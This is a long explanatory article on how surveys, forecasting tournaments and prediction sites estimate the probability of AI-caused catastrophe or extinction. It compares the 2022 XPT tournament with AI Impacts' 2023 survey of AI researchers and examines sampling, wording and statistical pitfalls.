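# Surveys and forecasting platforms on the probability of AI catastrophe, 2024 to 2026

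## What the figures measure and where they stood before 2024

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates, usually given as percentages, of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large share of humanity, drive humanity extinct, or permanently take away its control of the future. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)". No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't calculate its probability from past cases. Instead, they ask many people for their judgment and publish the median or average answer.

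Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe have become more numerous since 2024, and forecasters have shortened their timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching people at all tasks. Shorter timelines might be expected to come with higher estimates of danger. Comparing the headline percentages can't show whether those estimates rose, because two exercises can differ in whom they asked, what they counted as a disaster, what deadline they set, and how they combined hundreds of answers into one number.

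### Four ways of collecting the numbers

The simplest method is a one-off survey. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known series, which invites people who have published computer science papers; *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round. Readers know which population the survey invited. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), praises this feature of AI Impacts' work and regrets that his own institute's tournament lacked it. However, respondents may spend only a few minutes on a hard question, and the next round reaches a different mix of people.

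An expert panel avoids the second problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. A change between waves is then more likely to mean that somebody changed their mind, provided the people who drop out resemble those who stay. FRI started such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025.

On a forecasting site such as Metaculus, anyone with an account can enter a probability and revise it at any time. The site combines its users' current forecasts into a "community prediction". This gives a continuous record of forecasts on a question whose wording stays the same, though the people forecasting keep changing.

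In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays a fixed sum if an event occurs. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 4 cents, observers read the price as a probability of about 4%. These contracts are poorly suited to human extinction, because anyone who bet on it would not be alive to collect.

A more basic weakness of all four is that their accuracy is hard to check. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that forecasting tournaments fit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Even the final outcome may do little to show which forecast was better. If one group puts extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and another at 3%, they give survival a 99.62% and a 97% chance, so survival would be only very slight evidence for the first group's forecast.

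### Outcomes, deadlines and conditions

Headlines often conflate three outcomes. Forecasters usually define an AI catastrophe as an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. AI extinction means that AI causes humans to die out, though several forecasting questions also count a fall in world population to below 5,000. Some surveys ask about "extinction or disempowerment", where disempowerment means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, whether or not many people die.

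Extinction counts as "extinction or disempowerment" and, unless it is very slow, as catastrophe too, so a consistent respondent gives it the lowest probability. Either of the other two could be rated more likely, because an AI-designed plague could kill a billion people and leave human governments in charge, and machines could conceivably take over with few deaths. A 5% answer about catastrophe therefore does not express the same level of worry as a 5% answer about extinction or disempowerment, and neither can be converted into the other.

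The probability depends on the deadline as well as the outcome. A later deadline can raise the probability but not lower it, and a question with no deadline also covers everything after 2100. With a fixed deadline, the period covered shrinks as time passes. Someone asked in late 2022 about an event by 2030 was considering eight years, while someone asked in late 2026 is considering four. If both give the same probability, the implied risk per year has doubled. For questions about 2100, losing four years makes little difference.

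Conditional forecasts give a probability on the assumption that something else happens. FRI collected some in a follow-up questionnaire to its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world as deeply as such systems would. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 among 78 superforecasters (people selected for accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments) rose from 0.225% without the assumption to 1% with it. Among the twenty-odd AI experts who replied, it rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up did not repeat the tournament's population threshold, so the two questions differ slightly.

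Shorter AGI timelines can raise a person's overall probability of extinction without changing their probability conditional on AGI. The overall probability is the chance of AGI times the risk if it comes, plus the chance of no AGI times the risk if it does not. The median superforecaster in the follow-up gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. If one treats the medians as the views of a single person, which is a simplification, AGI worlds contribute 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, more than half of the 0.225% total. If that person raised the chance of AGI by 2070 to 90% and changed nothing else, the overall figure would rise fourfold to about 0.9%, while the conditional figure would remain 1%.

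So overall concern can rise steeply as timelines shorten, even if the conditional forecast stays flat. The conditional forecast should probably rise a little too, since earlier AGI leaves more years before 2100 in which things can go wrong. When FRI moved the deadline in the conditional question from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3%.

### Median and mean

Most exercises report a median, the middle answer, and some report a mean, the arithmetic average, as well or instead. Suppose nine people answer a question with 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 11%, because the 50% answer makes up about half of the total. If the two most worried people lower their estimates, one from 20 to 10% and the other from 50 to 20%, the median is still 5%, while the mean drops to about 6.6%. Someone reporting means could correctly say that the average estimate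 had fallen by two-fifths, although seven of the nine people had not changed their answers.

Forecasts of human extinction from AI are very lopsided. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT's raw data, covers 163 forecasts of the risk by 2100, from superforecasters and all kinds of experts together, and converts each into a yearly risk. It leaves out seven answers of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. The median yearly risk is 0.0129%, or about 1% by 2100. The mean is 0.120%, nine times as high. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is less than half the median. Over the whole period, the lowest 5% of forecasters put the risk at roughly one in a million or less, and the highest 5% put it at roughly 37% or more. The highest answer was about 92%.

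With a spread like that, the choice of statistic can affect the reported figure more than several years of changing opinion do. The median also has a flaw, because people tend to give round numbers. If many answers are exactly 1% or 5%, opinion can shift considerably on either side before the median moves, and then it may jump.

### The 2022 baseline

The most careful set of figures from before 2024 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, and the rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run risks in general. Matt Clancy, who had to choose among forecasts of biological disaster for *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), treats the tournament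 as the gold standard for that purpose but acknowledges that its forecasts may be wrong.

The work went through four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they discussed and revised.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that each side had to deal with the other's arguments, and participants revised again.
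4. Teams looked at what other teams had forecast and made final changes.

At every stage participants wrote out their reasons, which came to more than five million words.

FRI rewarded accuracy and persuasion separately. For short-range questions, it set aside money to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they state their honest beliefs. Because a payment in 2100 would be too distant to motivate participants, FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for long-range questions. Participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and scored better the closer they came. For persuasion, teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

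Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised on this basis. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, more precisely, that participants stated their own long-range beliefs with no reward attached, then made rewarded guesses about other people's answers. The published results rest mainly on the unrewarded beliefs, which weakens the argument that the XPT is better than a survey because money was at stake. FRI has some evidence for the method. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public on short-range questions, those rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as those rewarded for being right, and both groups beat people with no reward. It is unknown whether this holds for events eighty years away.

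These are the medians for AI at the close of the tournament, from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

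The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI is about eight times as high. The experts are not more pessimistic about every risk. Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which can be estimated using the geological record, near 0.004%. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published in July 2023.

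The AI experts and superforecasters were closer on when the technology would arrive than on what would follow. The experts' median date for "advanced AI", which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3%. In the written arguments, sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places, and expected regulation and human defences to work. Worried participants answered that there were many possible routes to extinction, including engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that efficiency would tempt people to hand critical systems over to AI.

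Other estimates from the time fall between those of the two groups or near the experts'. Hadshar cites Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI failure that cuts the population by more than 10% by 2100, and 1.9% for human extinction caused by AI. The 2022 researcher survey had a median of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction.

#### How firm the medians are

FRI published 95% confidence intervals with its medians. A reader commenting on the announcement noted that, for extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the interval was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for domain and non-domain experts, and five times for specialists in existential risk. Another commenter explained that the intervals, which look narrow for such a question, cover only uncertainty about each group's median. They leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty and the chance that the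 whole group is mistaken. Their width depends on how closely answers cluster around the median, so extreme answers barely affect it. The width is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so on sample size alone, an interval from 29 AI experts would be about 1.7 times as wide as one from 88 superforecasters.

The choice of participants is probably a larger source of error. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. FRI approached laboratories, universities and think tanks and asked its contacts to spread the word, and about 500 people applied. About 42% of the experts chosen had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. Selection could also have biased the results the other way. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce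 the risks to spend months forecasting them, and three superforecasters told him they would not join because they thought the experts were just wrong.

Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. FRI surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median probability for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the two expert groups. When FRI showed respondents the known odds of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a later version without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number available, so the tiny figure may mean little more than "very unlikely". At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. They are more used to small probabilities and their answers may be steadier, but the result is still a good reason to distrust any trend that spans a change in question format.

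It is unclear whether the superforecasters or the AI experts deserve more trust. Participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks. In the top fifth on that measure, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This is weak evidence, in part because the expert figure comes from five people. The superforecasters' advantage in predicting others' answers also came entirely from predicting fellow superforecasters, a small community whose members have talked to each other for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-range questions that have since resolved.

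#### Four months of argument

FRI had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% at the first stage to 3% at the last, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on this movement. The test that makes it statistically significant treats the forecasts as independent, but people on the same team had been talking for months. News during those months may also have changed people's forecasts. And 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, which makes the first and last stages harder to compare.

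In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people seek to confirm their existing beliefs when the prospect of being proved wrong is remote. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long term and overestimated how worried other people were.

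Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting on the announcement, described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for a reply, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. Better discussion might have narrowed the gap somewhat, but the XPT provides no evidence that it would have. The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about their forecasts. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

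#### From the close of the tournament to the end of 2023

XPT forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most people had used a capable chatbot. When FRI published the medians in July 2023, many readers took them for current opinion.

In March 2023 OpenAI followed by releasing GPT-4, a markedly stronger model. In May many of the best-known AI scientists and other leading figures in the field signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). After these events, it seemed reasonable to expect higher estimates in the next round of surveys.

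## The AI researcher survey published in January 2024

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. When it released the 2023 results in January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 5% was a median, it also covered outcomes other than extinction, and it was no higher than in 2022 or 2016. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, however, the date by which researchers expected machines to outdo humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier.

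### How AI Impacts ran the survey

AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. About 1,600 addresses did not work. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. These counts come from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in October 2025. The paper describes the survey as larger than any known earlier survey of AI researchers.

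AI Impacts first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by inviting two random groups of about 1,000 people and offering $50 to only one group. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views on AI risk would have less effect on who took part. However, it included links to earlier rounds and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, from which recipients could have guessed more about the topic.

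AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving each respondent a random selection of the questions. Everyone received a question about the overall impact of advanced AI, and later one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment. About half got one version, and a quarter got each of the others. This split explains the smaller totals on these questions, which some readers attributed to many people refusing to answer. People who saw a question answered it 96% of the time on average, and 95% of respondents reached the end. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the smaller groups make the results noisier but don't bias them.

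### Four questions about disaster

For the overall-impact question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as the stage at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then divided 100% among five outcomes for how "positive or negative" HLMI's effect on humanity would be "in the long run", ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

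The three more direct versions did not require respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. In each, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version gave the cause as "future AI advances" and set no deadline. The second narrowed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third used "future AI advances" again and added "within the next 100 years".

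| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact of HLMI "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any AI cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In one place, the journal article describes the last three figures as the shares of respondents who gave a probability "greater than 10%". This must be an error for "at least 10%", because if 51% had answered above 10% on the loss-of-control question, the median could not be exactly 10%.

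The 100-year version is closest to the XPT's question about extinction by 2100, on which AI experts gave a median of 3% and superforecasters 0.38%. However, the 100-year version also counts disempowerment, and its deadline is more than two decades later. None of the four questions matches the XPT's question about catastrophe.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. One respondent in ten gave such outcomes at least 25%, according to the January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. On average, respondents gave an extremely good outcome a 23% probability.

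The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome on the overall-impact question is 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause. One would expect the reverse, because extinction should count as extremely bad and the overall-impact question assumes that HLMI arrives. The format may partly explain the gap, since people who must divide 100% among five outcomes may leave little for the last. Some may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", which got 18% on average. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* pointed out that the answers would be consistent if some researchers think severe disempowerment would be good. The choice of question can double the mean, which is a larger effect than any change in the answers between 2022 and 2023.

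### What changed from 2022

AI Impacts kept the wording of these questions the same in both years, apart from the 100-year version, which it introduced in 2023. The table below also uses the same statistics for both years, but the 2023 respondents are different people from a wider range of venues.

| Question | Respondents, 2022 and 2023 | Statistic | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact "extremely bad" | 559 and 2,704 | Median | 5% | 5% |
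| | | Mean | 14% | 9% |
| | | Gave at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Any AI cause | 149 and 1,321 | Median | 5% | 5% |
| | | Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | 162 and 661 | Median | 10% | 10% |
| | | Mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| HLMI | 461 and 1,714 | Year with a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |

Answers to the two direct questions did not change detectably, but the 2022 groups were small, so opinion could have shifted by a few points in either direction without showing up. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the mean, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4 for any AI cause, and from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of about 3 for loss of control.

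The drop on the overall-impact question is too large to be chance. The mean fell by five points, and the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about one point if answers were as spread out as those on the direct questions. It is harder to say whether researchers became less worried, because respondents in 2023 also gave less probability to extremely good outcomes on average. Other signs of concern were mixed. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose slightly, from 68% to 70%. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI Impacts Survey* that the share who ranked the problem of getting AI to pursue what people actually want "among the most important" in the field fell from 21% to 13%.

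#### Could the new venues explain it?

In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, and about 58% of the people who opened it had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their HLMI forecasts differed from the other respondents' by only about a quarter of a year, so the wider pool can't account for a thirteen-year shift.

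The evidence on risk is thinner. The article reports that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, but its detailed comparison covers only dates. As a rough calculation, suppose NeurIPS and ICML authors had not changed their minds since 2022 and still gave "extremely bad" outcomes 14% on average. To pull the overall mean down to 9%, the other 42% of respondents would have had to average about 2%. Likewise, only about 24% of the newcomers could have given such outcomes a chance of 10% or more, half the rate among the old group. Such a wide split seems unlikely between groups that agree so closely on timing. It should also have lowered the answers to the direct questions, which did not fall.

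The two rounds also had different completion rates. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. Everyone was supposed to get the overall-impact question, but in 2022 only 559 of 738 people answered it. If those who left early were less worried than those who stayed, the 2022 figures were too high. In the most extreme case, where all 179 missing people would have answered zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%, and the share giving at least 10% would have been 36% instead of 48%. Early departures could explain much of the fall, but there is no evidence that the people who left were less worried. The same correction would also lower the 2022 means on the direct questions, turning the flat results there into a rise.

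The order of the questions may have mattered too. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists question order and flow among the changes from the 2022 survey. In 2023, a randomly chosen half of the respondents rated their concern about eleven scenarios, including deepfakes and growing inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Thinking first about everyday harms could make people assign lower probabilities to extreme ones. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so anyone could test this by comparing the two halves.

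#### Should earlier HLMI have raised the estimates?

The flat medians do not establish that researchers saw no connection between speed and danger. The overall-impact question is conditional on HLMI, and the two direct questions asked in both years have no deadline. Someone who was always sure that HLMI would come, and now only expects it sooner, would raise these answers only if they believed that a faster arrival is more dangerous in itself, for instance because it leaves less time for safety research. The 100-year version does have a deadline, but it has only one published result, so it cannot show a change.

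### How firm is the thirteen-year shift?

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date by averaging respondents' forecasts, so it is not the date that the middle respondent named. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and half gave its probability in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027, two years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and 50% in 2047. All of these forecasts assume that science continues without major disruption.

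Small changes in how AI Impacts asked the question had large effects on the answers. People who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts also asked a separate group when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. This is nearly the same as HLMI, but the group's 50% date was 2116. The group had first considered when four particular jobs, such as surgeon, would become automatable, and had not been told to assume that science would continue without disruption. Grace and her co-authors say they do not know what explains the gap of about 70 years between the two forecasts.

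Joshua Blake complained in January 2024 that the results depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curves, and wanted to see how much other shapes would change them. Adamczewski (2024) later analysed the ESPAI's date forecasts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends Adamczewski's open-source code to anyone who wants to try alternatives.

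These problems cast more doubt on the 2047 date than on the shift toward earlier dates, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of formats and the same method in both years. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the 50% date moved closer by about 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4) after trimming extreme answers. The date for full automation of labour came forward by 48 years. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less, with the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys coming forward by one year on average and 11 of them moving later. Researchers clearly came to expect human-level AI sooner, but the size of the change depends on what they were asked.

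### The 85% who did not reply

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, presented the results on an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) and soon faced questions about the response rate. A reader with the username lilly suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to take part, and noted that many medical journals won't publish surveys with response rates below 60%. A computer science professor had also told lilly that the results did not match the level of concern among colleagues.

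Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how strong the bias would have to be. Roughly 40% of respondents gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and he supposed that researchers this worried were three times as likely to reply as the others. For example, if 180 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 30% of them reply along with 10% of the other 820, there will be 54 worried replies and 82 unworried ones. Worried researchers would then make up about 40% of respondents but only 18% of all researchers, which Christiano rounds to 20%.

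He found a threefold effect implausible, and would have been surprised even by a twofold one, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences he saw between demographic groups were about 1.5 to 1. A bias of that size would mean the true share of AI researchers who see a substantial risk was about 30% if the survey overrepresented them, or 50% if it underrepresented them. Either figure would be at least a large minority.

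The median is more sensitive to response bias than Christiano's figure is. On the overall-impact question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be slightly under half and the true median would be below 5%. Christiano regards that much bias as plausible, and it would change the median reported in headlines without changing his conclusion.

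As one check for bias, AI Impacts compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents using public information. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average. None of this suggests that the risk figures are much too high. Respondents in industry and in academia had the same median on the direct questions, 5%, and those who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia would probably have raised the overall result. Highly cited researchers replied less often but gave similar answers. In the published breakdown, only people who had spent at least 20 years in their field had a noticeably lower figure, with 48% giving "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5% or more.

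AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's method, relies most on respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest answer was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and the next was "a little". People who chose either answer presumably did not take the survey to spread their fears about AI. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it.

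A cruder check also suggests that activists did not produce the median. Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". Even if all of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, excluding them would leave a group in which about 53% did the same.

The reverse problem, that dismissive researchers stayed away, is harder to rule out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to answer because many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace knows of a few such cases and thinks they are rare. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain their decision.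 Twelve people did, too few to settle the matter given the tens of thousands of invitations. Two of the twelve wanted to prevent consequences that they expected from this kind of research.

Getting more people to reply would be the best remedy, but paying them may not be enough. Lilly proposed paying a smaller sample $100 each, and Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". By comparison, a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

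Christiano also argued that non-response distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts the results of a single round. If the same kinds of people decline to take part every time, all the results shift by a similar amount and the trend stays about the same. The survey is therefore more useful for tracking changes in opinion than for measuring its level, as long as AI Impacts does not change how it recruits people.

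### A narrower risk with a higher estimate

Respondents gave a median probability of 10% to extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI, but only 5% to extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause. A consistent group would not rate the first as more likely, because the second includes it. thezvi compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler one that contains it.

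AI Impacts gave the two versions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. The medians also exaggerate the difference. Almost nobody answers 7%, so the median is 5% when 47% of a group answers 10% or more, but jumps to 10% when 51% does. thezvi thinks about 8% would be a fairer summary of both.

The difference is still probably real. The means are 19.4% and 16.2%, and given the published standard deviations, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A separate sample in 2022 showed a similar gap in the same direction. One of thezvi's readers suggested that the 100-year deadline could explain some of the inconsistencies. It could explain why the version with a deadline has a lower mean than the one without, but not this gap, because neither of these two versions has a deadline. More likely, mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong makes disaster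 easier to imagine. The effect is about three percentage points, so a change of that size between two differently worded questions would be very weak evidence of a trend.

### Do people who answer 5% mean 5%?

Joshua Blake suspected that many respondents answered 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". He regarded the published median as an upper bound on what AI researchers really believe. Christiano, who defended the survey on other points, agreed that most respondents had not thought seriously about the subject and considered this a much bigger complication than non-response.

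AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million, and feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. It also notes that many respondents gave 10% or more. If respondents used 5% to mean a tiny probability, it would be odd for so many answers to be well above 5% and so few to be near it.

That is a good argument against the idea that 5% means something like one in a million, but it does less to show that 5% is a considered estimate, as opposed to 2% or 10%. The respondents who had barely thought about the issue only partly support AI Impacts' case. Their answers show that committed worriers did not create the median, but also that people produce the same number with almost no reflection. The number is not quite automatic, though, since Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% for "extremely bad" in 2019 when they put similar outcome categories to researchers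 who had published at NeurIPS or ICML.

When many respondents choose the same round number, the median can also stay the same while other answers shift. The overall-impact median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean and the share of respondents giving at least 10% both fell substantially between the last two surveys.

#### The "1 in X" format

A more radical doubt comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with the public, in which the median for AI extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of about 600,000. The respondents, who were college graduates, were shown the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and also switched from giving a percentage to filling in the X in "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% would become roughly one in 12 million, and the survey would seem to show that they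 consider the danger negligible.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that comparisons with rare events would lower researchers' estimates. Grace knows of only one case in which this effect was observed. Nobody has shown that answers in the new format are more accurate, and a list of rare accidents may itself pull people towards tiny numbers. She also argues that if such comparisons reliably lowered estimates, people who have thought longer about AI risk should give lower figures, since they have had more chances to see them, but they give somewhat higher ones. However, people may think longer about AI risk because it worries them, which weakens this last argument.

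For now, the experiment is a serious reason to distrust the absolute level of the estimates, but it gives little information about whether they are rising or falling. AI Impacts asked for percentages in both 2022 and 2023, so the format could have caused or hidden a change between those years only if its effect grew or shrank.

### Are AI researchers the right people to ask?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that building AI systems does not make someone good at predicting what society will do with them, and that specialists have often forecast poorly in their own subjects. The survey's respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Their forecasts also differed by about 70 years between two descriptions of almost the same milestone, which suggests that many have no settled view. Grace and her co-authors think the averages could still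 be informative because errors in opposite directions cancel out, though this fails if most respondents are wrong in the same direction.

Critics interviewed by Scientific American raised stronger objections. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, and noted that AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their numbers. He would prefer to fund research on each risk and benefit separately. He also objected to questions that make respondents assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. That criticism applies to the overall-impact question but not to the three direct ones, where the estimates were higher. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking the survey and complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying any mechanism. The loss-of-control version does specify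 a cause, in very general terms, and it received the highest estimates.

Some objections concerned the survey's funding and its choice of participants. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would make no sense to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish at those conferences might well have answered differently, but they are few compared with the thousands who publish at the six venues AI Impacts chose.

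AI Impacts considers the numbers rough guesses, useful mainly for disproving the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. But it acknowledges that the questions group extinction with disempowerment and other terrible outcomes, and that some respondents wrote in comments that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many researchers expect AI to kill everyone, and the headlines of January 2024 overstated what respondents had said. Of those asked, 55% thought other people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers evidently believe both that the public is confused and that the risk is not zero.

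### The missing 2024 round

AI Impacts carried out a fourth survey in 2024, with nearly the same questions. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". In June 2026 the organisation's FAQ still listed them as "coming soon". At least one prediction market has let people bet on the next median.

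The most recent published answers in the series therefore date from October 2023, before most of the progress that has since shortened other forecasters' timelines. Comparing the 2023 and 2024 answers could be more reliable than comparing those from 2022 and 2023, because by 2023 AI Impacts had already expanded the survey to six venues and reduced the share of respondents who quit early to 5%. If AI Impacts kept the 100-year question, the 2024 survey would also be the first to repeat an ESPAI question about extinction or disempowerment within a set period.

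## The 2024 studies of why forecasters disagree about AI risk

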